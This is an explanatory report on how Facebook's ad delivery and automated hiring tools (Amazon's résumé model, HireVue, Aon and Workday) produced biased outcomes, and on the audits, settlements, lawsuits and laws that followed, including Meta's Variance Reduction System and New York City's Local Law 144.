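Either of two steps can exclude people from seeing an advertisement on Facebook. The advertiser first chooses which users are eligible to see it, a step called targeting. Facebook's software then chooses which of those users see it, a step called delivery.

In 2016, ProPublica reporters tested Facebook's targeting by placing housing advertisements that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", which Facebook inferred from their activity on the site. Facebook promised a system to catch and review discriminatory advertisements, but in 2017 it approved the reporters' rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans and Jews. ProPublica also showed that employers could use Facebook's targeting options to exclude people by age or sex.

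Those tests required little more than an advertiser's account, because Facebook offered the options openly. Delivery is harder to audit because it depends on an auction that Facebook runs whenever it has space to show someone an advertisement. The advertisement with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Facebook's software usually sets the bid within the advertiser's budget. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose the bid for a job advertisement is $10 per click, its quality score is worth $0.05, and the software predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. The advertisement is then worth $0.25 for him and $0.15 for her. If the best competing advertisement is worth $0.20 for both of them, he sees the job advertisement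 and she does not.

Advertising prices can also skew an audience, even without biased data. In an earlier experiment by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, an advertisement for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click. They suspected fewer women saw it because competition from other advertisers made women more expensive to reach.

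### How a picture changed the audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements to measure how delivery affects an advertisement's audience. They first tested Lambrecht and Tucker's suspicion by running the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The cheapest versions reached audiences that were more than 55% male, and the most expensive reached audiences less than 45% male. This fits the idea that advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions for women.

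The researchers then held the budget constant and varied the content. One advertisement linked to a bodybuilding website and another to a women's magazine with cosmetics coverage. With blank pictures and no text, the bodybuilding advertisement's audience was 48% male and the magazine advertisement's was 40% male. Adding text and a headline made little difference, but adding pictures raised the first share to 91% and lowered the second to 5%. When the researchers swapped the pictures about six and a half hours into another run, the two audiences almost reversed within an hour. Men and women had not significantly changed how often they clicked, so their reactions could not explain the reversal.

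The researchers made some of the pictures 98% transparent to test whether software was analyzing them. Users saw a white square, but a computer could still process the image. Across the United States, these pictures reached an audience that was 58% male when they showed stereotypically masculine subjects, compared with 44% for stereotypically feminine ones. Facebook must therefore have classified the images automatically and used the results to choose an audience. The experiment could not identify the data behind those choices, but the likely source is users' responses to earlier advertisements, which platforms use to decide who sees new ones.

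Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an advertisement, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose race is in the public record, and took the white voters from some parts of the state and the Black voters from others. They could then estimate the racial mix of an advertisement's audience from Facebook's report on where people saw it. About 10% of the advertisements went to people outside the chosen areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

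They used this method for 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each, and ran every advertisement at the same time with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The users who saw advertisements for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Audiences for housing advertisements differed less, but an estimated 27% of the users who saw an advertisement for luxury rentals were white, compared with 49% for one offering cheap houses for sale. The researchers ran each housing advertisement twice, swapping the areas that the Black and white voters came from, so local demand for a kind of home could not account for the gap.

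These figures cover only the researchers' own advertisements, so they do not measure how skewed the audience of a typical advertisement is. They show that the platform can cause the skew, because all the job advertisements faced the same competition for the same people, and prices alone would have given them similar audiences.

### Whether qualifications explain the skew

Facebook could still argue that it was finding qualified people. If most experienced lumberjacks are men, a system that targets experienced lumberjacks will mostly reach men, and American employment law allows some preferences based on qualifications that a job genuinely requires.

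Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to distinguish between the two explanations. They paired real vacancies that required similar qualifications but were at companies whose workforces differed by sex. For example, delivering for the pizza chain Domino's and the grocery service Instacart takes much the same skills, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart drivers are mostly women. The researchers advertised both jobs at the same time to an audience balanced by sex. If delivery depended only on qualifications, both ads should have reached a similar mix of men and women.

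Facebook's audiences differed significantly by sex, while the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. The result rules out qualifications as the explanation, but not interest, because women may be more likely to click on a grocery job. Whether a difference in interest would excuse the platform is a legal and moral question. Some of that difference may exist because employers historically hired men for one job and women for the other. A system that relies on past clicks will keep showing each job to the group that already holds it.

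The LinkedIn finding is weaker evidence than the Facebook finding, since failing to detect a skew does not prove that none exists. But it suggests that a large advertising business can operate without a skew as obvious as Facebook's.

### Why the 2019 settlement was not enough

The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American coalition that fights housing discrimination, sued Facebook in 2018 over its ad targeting options. In related litigation, Facebook relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. The company argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads".

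In March 2019 Facebook settled with the alliance, the ACLU and the Communications Workers of America, a trade union. Housing Online reports that advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age, gender or ZIP code, and that Facebook removed targeting categories related to race, religion and sexual orientation. Later that month the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) brought its own case, which also covered ad delivery. Facebook replied that HUD had no evidence of discrimination by Facebook's delivery system. Ali and colleagues published their results within days.

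The researchers' experiments had used no discriminatory targeting, so the settlement would not have prevented the skew they found. It may even have given delivery more influence, because advertisers with fewer targeting options choose broader audiences and leave more of the selection to Facebook's software. In the test with invisible pictures, the gap between masculine and feminine images was about 4 percentage points when the researchers used limited lists of people and 14 points when they made the whole country eligible.

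Facebook had also changed its "lookalike" tool, which took an advertiser's list of existing customers and found other users who resembled them. A landlord with mostly white tenants could use it to find mostly white applicants without mentioning race. For housing, job and credit advertisements, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which did the same thing without considering traits such as age and gender. The computer scientist Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues audited the replacement and found that demographic bias persisted, probably because people's interests and online habits act as proxies for the traits the tool ignored. Facebook's parent company, Meta, called the tool "an early way to address concerns" and announced its withdrawal in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for Housing, Employment and Credit Advertisers* (2022).

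HUD referred its case to the Justice Department, which sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the same day. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the federal Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest civil penalty the law allowed. The sum was trivial for Meta, and the more important term required it to build a system that would correct a housing advertisement's audience while the advertisement was running. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been a matter of will rather than feasibility.

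### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for American housing advertisements in January 2023. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The system first sets a target for the makeup of the audience, called the eligible ratio. It takes the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and calculates each group's share of all the advertisements shown to them. The ratio depends on both the size of each group and how much time its members spend on the platform.

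Once the advertisement is running, the system calculates what share of its impressions (the times it has appeared) went to each group. Meta uses the gender that users report, estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The system then calculates the variance, Meta's term for half the sum of the absolute gaps between the two sets of shares. If the eligible ratio is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, but the advertisement's impressions are 10%, 15%, 65% and 10%, the variance is (10 + 5 + 15 + 0) / 2 = 15%. This means 15% of the impressions would have to move from one group to another to make the shares match.

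To reduce the variance, a model applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid before each auction. In the earlier example, raising the $10 bid to $16 for the woman would increase the advertisement's total value from $0.15 to $0.21, enough to beat the competitor's $0.20. The system keeps measuring the audience and adjusting the bids as the advertisement runs.

The model uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance to predict which adjustment will help, without receiving an individual's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those traits directly. The distinction may still matter legally, since using them directly could count as disparate treatment. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's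 technical paper, calls the VRS a "post-processing method". The VRS changes the bids but not the click predictions, so any bias in those predictions remains.

### What the compliance reports showed

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance stayed below 10% or 5%, so Meta did not have to correct every advertisement. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved it. The table combines figures from two Guidehouse reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*. The 2023 report covers January to April 2023, and the 2024 report covers May to August 2024. Both sets of figures are for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

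| Variance | 2023 target | 2023 result | 2024 target | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, and its results improved as the targets rose. About one in six housing advertisements in the 2024 report still exceeded the 10% limit for race.

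Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, without data on individual users, so it could check the arithmetic more easily than the underlying counts. It also created artificial data to test Meta's calculations. The privacy noise lowered the share of artificial advertisements with variance below 5% from 54.2% to an average of 32.9%. Such noise would usually make Meta's results look worse. Guidehouse also found that the results depended on the software's confidence threshold for assigning someone a race, although it considered Meta's choice of 50% reasonable.

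Imana and colleagues object to the targets. Because the system counts impressions instead of people, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would count as perfectly equal. Small and large advertisements also count equally towards coverage. In a sample of political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions, the largest 19% of advertisements accounted for about 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions while leaving most impressions uncorrected. This is a loophole in the settlement, but the calculation is not evidence that Meta used it.

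Another weakness is that the system can reduce variance by showing an advertisement to fewer people in one group without showing it to more people in the other. In the auction example, cutting the bid for the man from $10 to $7 would lower the total value to $0.19, so he would no longer see the job advertisement. The woman would not see it either unless the system also raised the bid for her.

The researchers ran 36 pairs of advertisements, declaring one in each pair as housing, which switched the VRS on, and leaving the other undeclared. The advertisements were for products such as golf and insurance, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing advertisements. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. This somewhat overstates the system's performance, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated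 them from the average audience of the advertisements that used the VRS. Differences by sex were mostly small even without the VRS.

With the VRS on, the same budget also reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost about 12% more. Upturn (2025), two of whose staff had worked on the 2019 audit, likewise criticised the extra cost to advertisers as unnecessary in a guide to the system. Imana and colleagues supported that view by dividing a $20 budget equally between four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This simple method generally reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign with the VRS. But to offer it, Meta would have to sort users by race and sex, which the VRS's bidding model was designed to avoid.

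Meta had promised to extend the VRS voluntarily to job and credit advertisements, and said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to do so later that year. The court-approved targets did not apply to those categories, and the correction seems to have been much weaker there. When Imana and colleagues declared an advertisement for a hair product as housing, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. The share was 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit offer, and 60% to 65% with no declaration. They tested only one product and three audiences, but the difference appeared in all three audiences.

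### After the settlement's term

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gave 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight and regular reviews. The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, shows that on 9 July Meta still required advertisers of housing, jobs and financial services to declare the category and accept limited targeting. Advertisers can see those restrictions when they place an advertisement, but they have never been able to see how the VRS changes their bids, so they might not notice if Meta weakened it or turned it off. An outside auditor could check by repeating the paired test.

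The settlement also did not cover education. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, adapted their earlier method by pairing for-profit colleges that enrol many Black students with comparable public universities. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' advertisements to a larger share of Black users. Unlike with job advertisements, the harm here comes from being shown the advertisement, because for-profit colleges have often left students with heavy debts and poor prospects. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in the city's Superior Court, alleging that it steered Black users towards for-profit colleges and white users towards public universities. The case relies on local civil rights and consumer protection law, so it does not depend on whether the federal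 government is willing to enforce disparate impact rules.

### Job advertisements in Europe

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, reproduced the American findings with European users before the campaign group Global Witness ran its own tests. Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook still showed the ads selectively to men or women, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann.

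Bureau Clara Wichmann took the evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Later that year France's Defender of Rights, the national equality body, made a similar finding of indirect discrimination after a complaint from Global Witness and two French women's organisations. Meta disagreed with the French decision. Neither body can order a company to change its software, so their findings can take effect only through Meta's cooperation or a later court case.

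Meta has pointed out that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. Its guide for developers, *Ads and Commerce*, confirms that its software changes the gender selection in these categories to "all genders". But the complaints concerned how Meta delivered the advertisements, and Global Witness had not restricted its audiences by gender. Meta gave much the same answer in 2019, before it built a system that adjusts the delivery of American advertisements.

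## Hiring software, from Amazon's abandoned tool to the Workday lawsuit

Software may score a job application before any recruiter reads it. Rejected applicants rarely learn whether software played a part, and employers and their software suppliers hold nearly all the data that could reveal a bias. Advocates have therefore had less evidence than they had on face analysis or online advertising. The evidence for the best-known example, a tool that Amazon abandoned, comes from a single news report. The largest lawsuit, against the software company Workday, began in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's products discriminate.

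### Amazon's résumé tool

In October 2018 the Reuters journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported that Amazon had built software to rate job applicants from one to five stars and then abandoned it. His sources, five unnamed people familiar with the project, said Amazon had been working on the software since 2014. A team in Edinburgh built about 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés sent to the company over ten years. Most of those résumés came from men.

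By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring software favoured men for software developer and other technical jobs. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills, which most applicants listed, and favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

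Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it could not rule out discrimination through other terms. Deleting one column was enough in the worked example at the start, but a model that uses 50,000 terms may have thousands of weak proxies. Even a harmless-looking verb like "executed" can be a proxy if one group uses it more than another. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

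Amazon published neither the models nor any test results, so nobody outside the company knows how large the penalties were. Dastin did not explain exactly what the models were trained to predict. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* describes the training data as hiring records that showed a tendency to hire men, which would suggest label bias or historical bias. Reuters referred only to résumés that people had submitted, and a shortage of women among those could have been enough to cause the problem. Adding more women's résumés would help only if that shortage was the cause.

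The tool also recommended unqualified people, sometimes almost at random, so Amazon might have dropped it even without the bias. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The story is good evidence that a rich and capable developer found this kind of bias and did not trust its own fix, but it does not establish that any woman lost a job because of the tool.

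### Complaints about video interviews and personality tests

Amazon found the fault in its own tool, but when an employer buys software from a supplier, advocates usually have to rely on the supplier's marketing and applicants' memories. Several advocates have taken that material to regulators.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about HireVue in November 2019. HireVue sold employers a system for recorded video interviews that scored candidates partly on their facial movements, along with their voices and choice of words. EPIC argued that the scoring was unproven and possibly biased, and that candidates could not find out how it worked. It also accused HireVue of deceiving the public by denying that it used facial recognition. This accusation relied on a broad definition of facial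 recognition that included analysing faces without trying to identify anyone, as HireVue did.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments, saying that images added little to what its software could predict from candidates' words. The FTC had not ordered the change, and press criticism may have mattered as much as the complaint. HireVue also released a summary of an outside audit, but the audit concerned assessments for early-career jobs and did not settle whether the facial analysis had been biased.

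The ACLU used the same law on deceptive business practices against Aon, a consulting firm that sells recruitment tests. Its May 2024 complaint to the FTC covered a personality test, a video interview tool and a game-like test of cognitive ability. Aon had advertised its products as free of bias. The ACLU alleged that the personality test measured traits such as liveliness and positivity, which overlap with signs of autism and depression, and that Aon's own figures showed racial gaps on the cognitive test. Aon replied that its assessments followed legal and professional guidelines and that clients used them alongside other checks. Most of this complaint is about the choice of questions, which better training data would not fix, because a test can measure liveliness accurately and still exclude autistic people from jobs that do not require it.

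In March 2025 the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC against HireVue and the accounting software company Intuit. They represented an Indigenous, deaf woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning in her HireVue interview and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". The ACLU argued that automatic speech recognition makes more errors with deaf speakers and with some dialects. Intuit said it provides accommodations to all applicants who need them. HireVue's chief executive said the complaint rested on a mistake, because Intuit had not used an AI assessment for that interview. If he is right, the claim about biased software fails, although the refusal of captions could still be unlawful.

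### What the Workday lawsuit alleges

Many large employers receive job applications through Workday's online systems. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures, which come from a Workday witness. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product, and employers made more than 27 million offers.

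Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. In one case, described in Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), he says he applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that software could treat this as a sign of his race. Several other applicants over 40 have since joined the case.

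The plaintiffs say the alleged bias arises because Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces. In such a system, the label would be something like "this person works here". If most of a company's engineers are young white men, the model would learn which résumé features distinguish them and recommend applicants who share those features. Capable people the company had never hired could not appear in the data as successes. The complaint also describes a tool that tracks which candidates an employer disfavours and then recommends similar people less often, which would create a feedback loop.

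Workday denies that it trains its software this way. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools only compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer asked for, and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". The point about protected characteristics is a poor answer to the claim, because software can discriminate through proxies for them. Comparing only qualifications would be a good defence, if the description is accurate. A program that matches the skills in a résumé to those in a job posting does not need past hires as labels, so it would not be trained to copy the existing workforce. It could still favour some groups in other ways, for instance if it included a language model whose output changed with applicants' names.

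Workday and the plaintiffs are partly describing different products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) discusses two. Candidate Skills Match, which fits Workday's description, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs' claim about existing employees concerns the Workday Assessment Connector. Workday's lawyers called it a mere bridge to other companies' AI features, but the judge noted that they had offered no evidence for this. Nobody has yet shown in court how either tool was trained.

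### Whether a software supplier can be liable

Federal law on job discrimination mainly binds employers and employment agencies. Workday first argued that it is neither, because it sells software and its customers do the hiring. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it.

Her July 2024 ruling on the new version is the most influential decision in the case so far. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers. But she accepted that it could be liable as its customers' agent. An employer is still bound by the law when it delegates part of its hiring, and under this theory the party it delegates to is bound too. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let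 Workday's software reject some applicants and advance others, which are traditional parts of hiring. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer would have chosen the criterion.

Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those based on disparate impact. These rulings did not establish that Workday had discriminated, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

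The EEOC supported Mobley in a brief in April 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency later deleted the AI guidance it had cited. The federal government has since turned against disparate impact claims, which leaves such cases largely to private plaintiffs and the states.

According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases, Lin found the allegation plausible because of the number of rejections, their timing and the claim about biased training data. The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it seems. By the plaintiffs' own figures, about 92% of applications in 2024 ended without an offer. If every application had the same independent chance of success, roughly one in 2,700 people who sent 100 of them would receive no offers, which could be a great many people on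 a platform of this size. Long runs without an offer must be more common in reality, because some applicants are less qualified than others or aim for jobs that attract more competition.

A rejection in the middle of the night is better evidence that no person read the application. But the employer may have set its own automatic filter, such as one that excludes anyone without a required licence. The judge's spreadsheet comparison implies that Workday would not be liable for that filter's rejections.

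### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim through a collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which each person has to opt into. She defined the group as everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must have had their application scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI, and either the employer received a result other than a recommendation to hire or the software rejected the person automatically.

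Workday objected that it does not make recommendations. Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and reasoned that a "low" score could count as denying a recommendation. She left the two sides to work out whether a "good" or "fair" score should count as well.

Workday also argued, more persuasively, that employers can switch the AI features on or off, and that a tool that learns from a company's staff might favour younger people at one company and older people at another. Lin answered that big discrimination cases often involve a policy whose effects vary by region or department, and that statistics can still show its overall effect. She added that Workday could raise the point again once both sides had gathered evidence.

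Workday also warned that the invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period. "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," Lin wrote. In July 2025 she included applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, AI tools that Workday acquired in 2024. That December she approved a plan for notifying people, and more than 15,000 had joined by November 2026.

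At this stage, Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the members faced a common policy, so the size of the group doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Meeting that test meant only that other applicants would hear about the lawsuit.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had already taken that view. The law forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities because of age. Those who read it narrowly stress the words "his employees" and the later reference to the person's "status as an employee".

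AARP and AARP Foundation (2026), the American organisation for people over 50 and its charitable arm, filed a brief that stressed the second phrase. They argued that Congress would not have written "any individual" if it had meant to protect only employees, since it used "employee" alone elsewhere in the statute. They also relied on the Supreme Court's statement that this law and Title VII should mean the same thing where they use the same words. The foundation's lawyers had litigated over this sentence for years. They had helped to win a 2017 ruling for applicants from the same California court and had lost one of the two appeals. In January, Mobley's lawyers, whom Lin had accused of unreasonable delay, had told her that the foundation might join them as co-counsel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

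On 6 March, Lin ruled that applicants may bring such claims (HR Dive, 2026). Workday had pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to add applicants to the law explicitly, which might suggest that the law did not already cover them. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar reasoning. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*), so a higher court could still reject the age claim after years of further litigation.

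Even if the ruling survives, the age law protects workers less than Title VII does. According to Generations, the journal of the American Society on Aging, an employer does not have to prove business necessity, only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which employers "can almost always" do. Older workers also cannot win by identifying an equally good practice that does less harm.

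A ruling on evidence may matter more for the outcome. Workday says in its public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests its products for bias, and the plaintiffs asked to see the data. On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the tests to give legal advice. She also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by advertising that the tests existed. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a summary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers who defend employers, describes the ruling and recommends that other companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing for this reason. The advice is sensible for a defendant, but it would keep the most informative audits from anyone who wanted to check them.

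Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Some of the employers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce yearly counts of its own staff by race and sex, because it uses the same AI tools when it hires. In an earlier dispute, recorded in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the plaintiffs had asked for the group membership of the people in Workday's evaluation data. Workday answered that no such data existed, and the court accepted this.

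On 22 June Lin let two further claims go ahead, one under California's own discrimination law and one concerning disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the state law can apply because Workday allegedly designs and operates the software from its California headquarters. Under that law, a company that carries out part of an employer's hiring is liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is. On the disability claim, Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives the example of gaps in someone's employment history, which could act as a proxy for illness. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Workday called the remaining claims false.

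### The dispute over a class action

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and filed a motion to break up the age collective. If she granted that motion, the people who had joined the collective would have to pursue their claims separately, which few could afford.

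Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that the plaintiffs have combined three different tools. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might reconsider. Two companies built the tools and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which to use and how to configure them. This is a serious difficulty for a theory based on training data, because evidence that one model had learned from a skewed workforce would prove nothing about a model that another company had trained on different data. The plaintiffs could respond by measuring the effect of each tool separately.

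Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the plaintiffs' data does not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs have no expert evidence that older applicants fared worse or that the software was the cause. But the missing data does not show that the software treats ages equally. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. The plaintiffs had tried and failed to get applicant data from Workday, and Beeler's order left them to seek it from hundreds of employers.

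Workday also pointed out that the people who joined the age claim had applied to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and described rejection or silence from both groups. This point is weaker than it looks, because about 92% of applications fail anyway, so nearly everyone will report rejection or silence from any group of employers. A real comparison would need success rates. If 8% of older applicants received offers where the tools were off and 5% where they were on, while the rate for younger applicants stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the software, yet almost all the older applicants would still report rejection or silence from both groups.

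Workday adds that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The company's own systems should help check this, since its lawyers acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and that, with a customer's consent, it can look up the score an applicant received from Candidate Skills Match.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide who can sue together, leaving the question of whether any of the tools discriminates for a later stage.

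### New York City's audit law

Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to obtain the kind of figures that New York City has required some employers to publish since July 2023. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers software that scores or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

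The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratio compares selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The median method can hide a large disparity in who gets interviews. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 520 from the first and 480 from the second score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But if the employer interviews only the 100 top scorers, and 80 of them come from the first group, the selection rates are 8% and 2% and the ratio is 0.25.

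An employer that gets a bad result only has to publish it, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would have provided no evidence on most of the claims in the Workday case.

Advocates had wanted a broader law. An early version of the bill called for auditors to assess tools against the city's whole employment discrimination law, which also covers age and disability. The final law covered only sex, race and ethnicity. The city's consumer and worker protection department narrowed it further in its rules. The law now applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters glance at a score and then decide for themselves can conclude that the law does not apply. Alexandra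 Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, told the New York Times in 2023 that the city had watered down what could have been a landmark law.

Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell these employers apart from those ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

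Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but this does not show that hiring software in New York is mostly fair. A rejected applicant could use a poor result as evidence in court, so an employer that gets one has a strong incentive to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law does not cover it, rather than publish the audit.

The city has done little to find out which employers are evading the law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found that enforcement was ineffective. The department mostly waited for complaints, and it had received only two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.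 The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and operators sent three quarters of them to the wrong place. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well because applicants who receive no notice can't know that a tool scored them.

### Other laws for hiring software

Several states have instead applied ordinary discrimination law to these tools. California regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decisions, and require employers to keep related records for four years. Whether an employer tested its software for bias can count for or against it in a lawsuit. An employer that wants credit for its tests will presumably have to disclose them, which would reduce the appeal of keeping them privileged. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory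 effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

Workday maintains that its customers are responsible for their own hiring decisions. Mills reports that employers in Connecticut can no longer use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, under a law that took effect on 1 October 2026.

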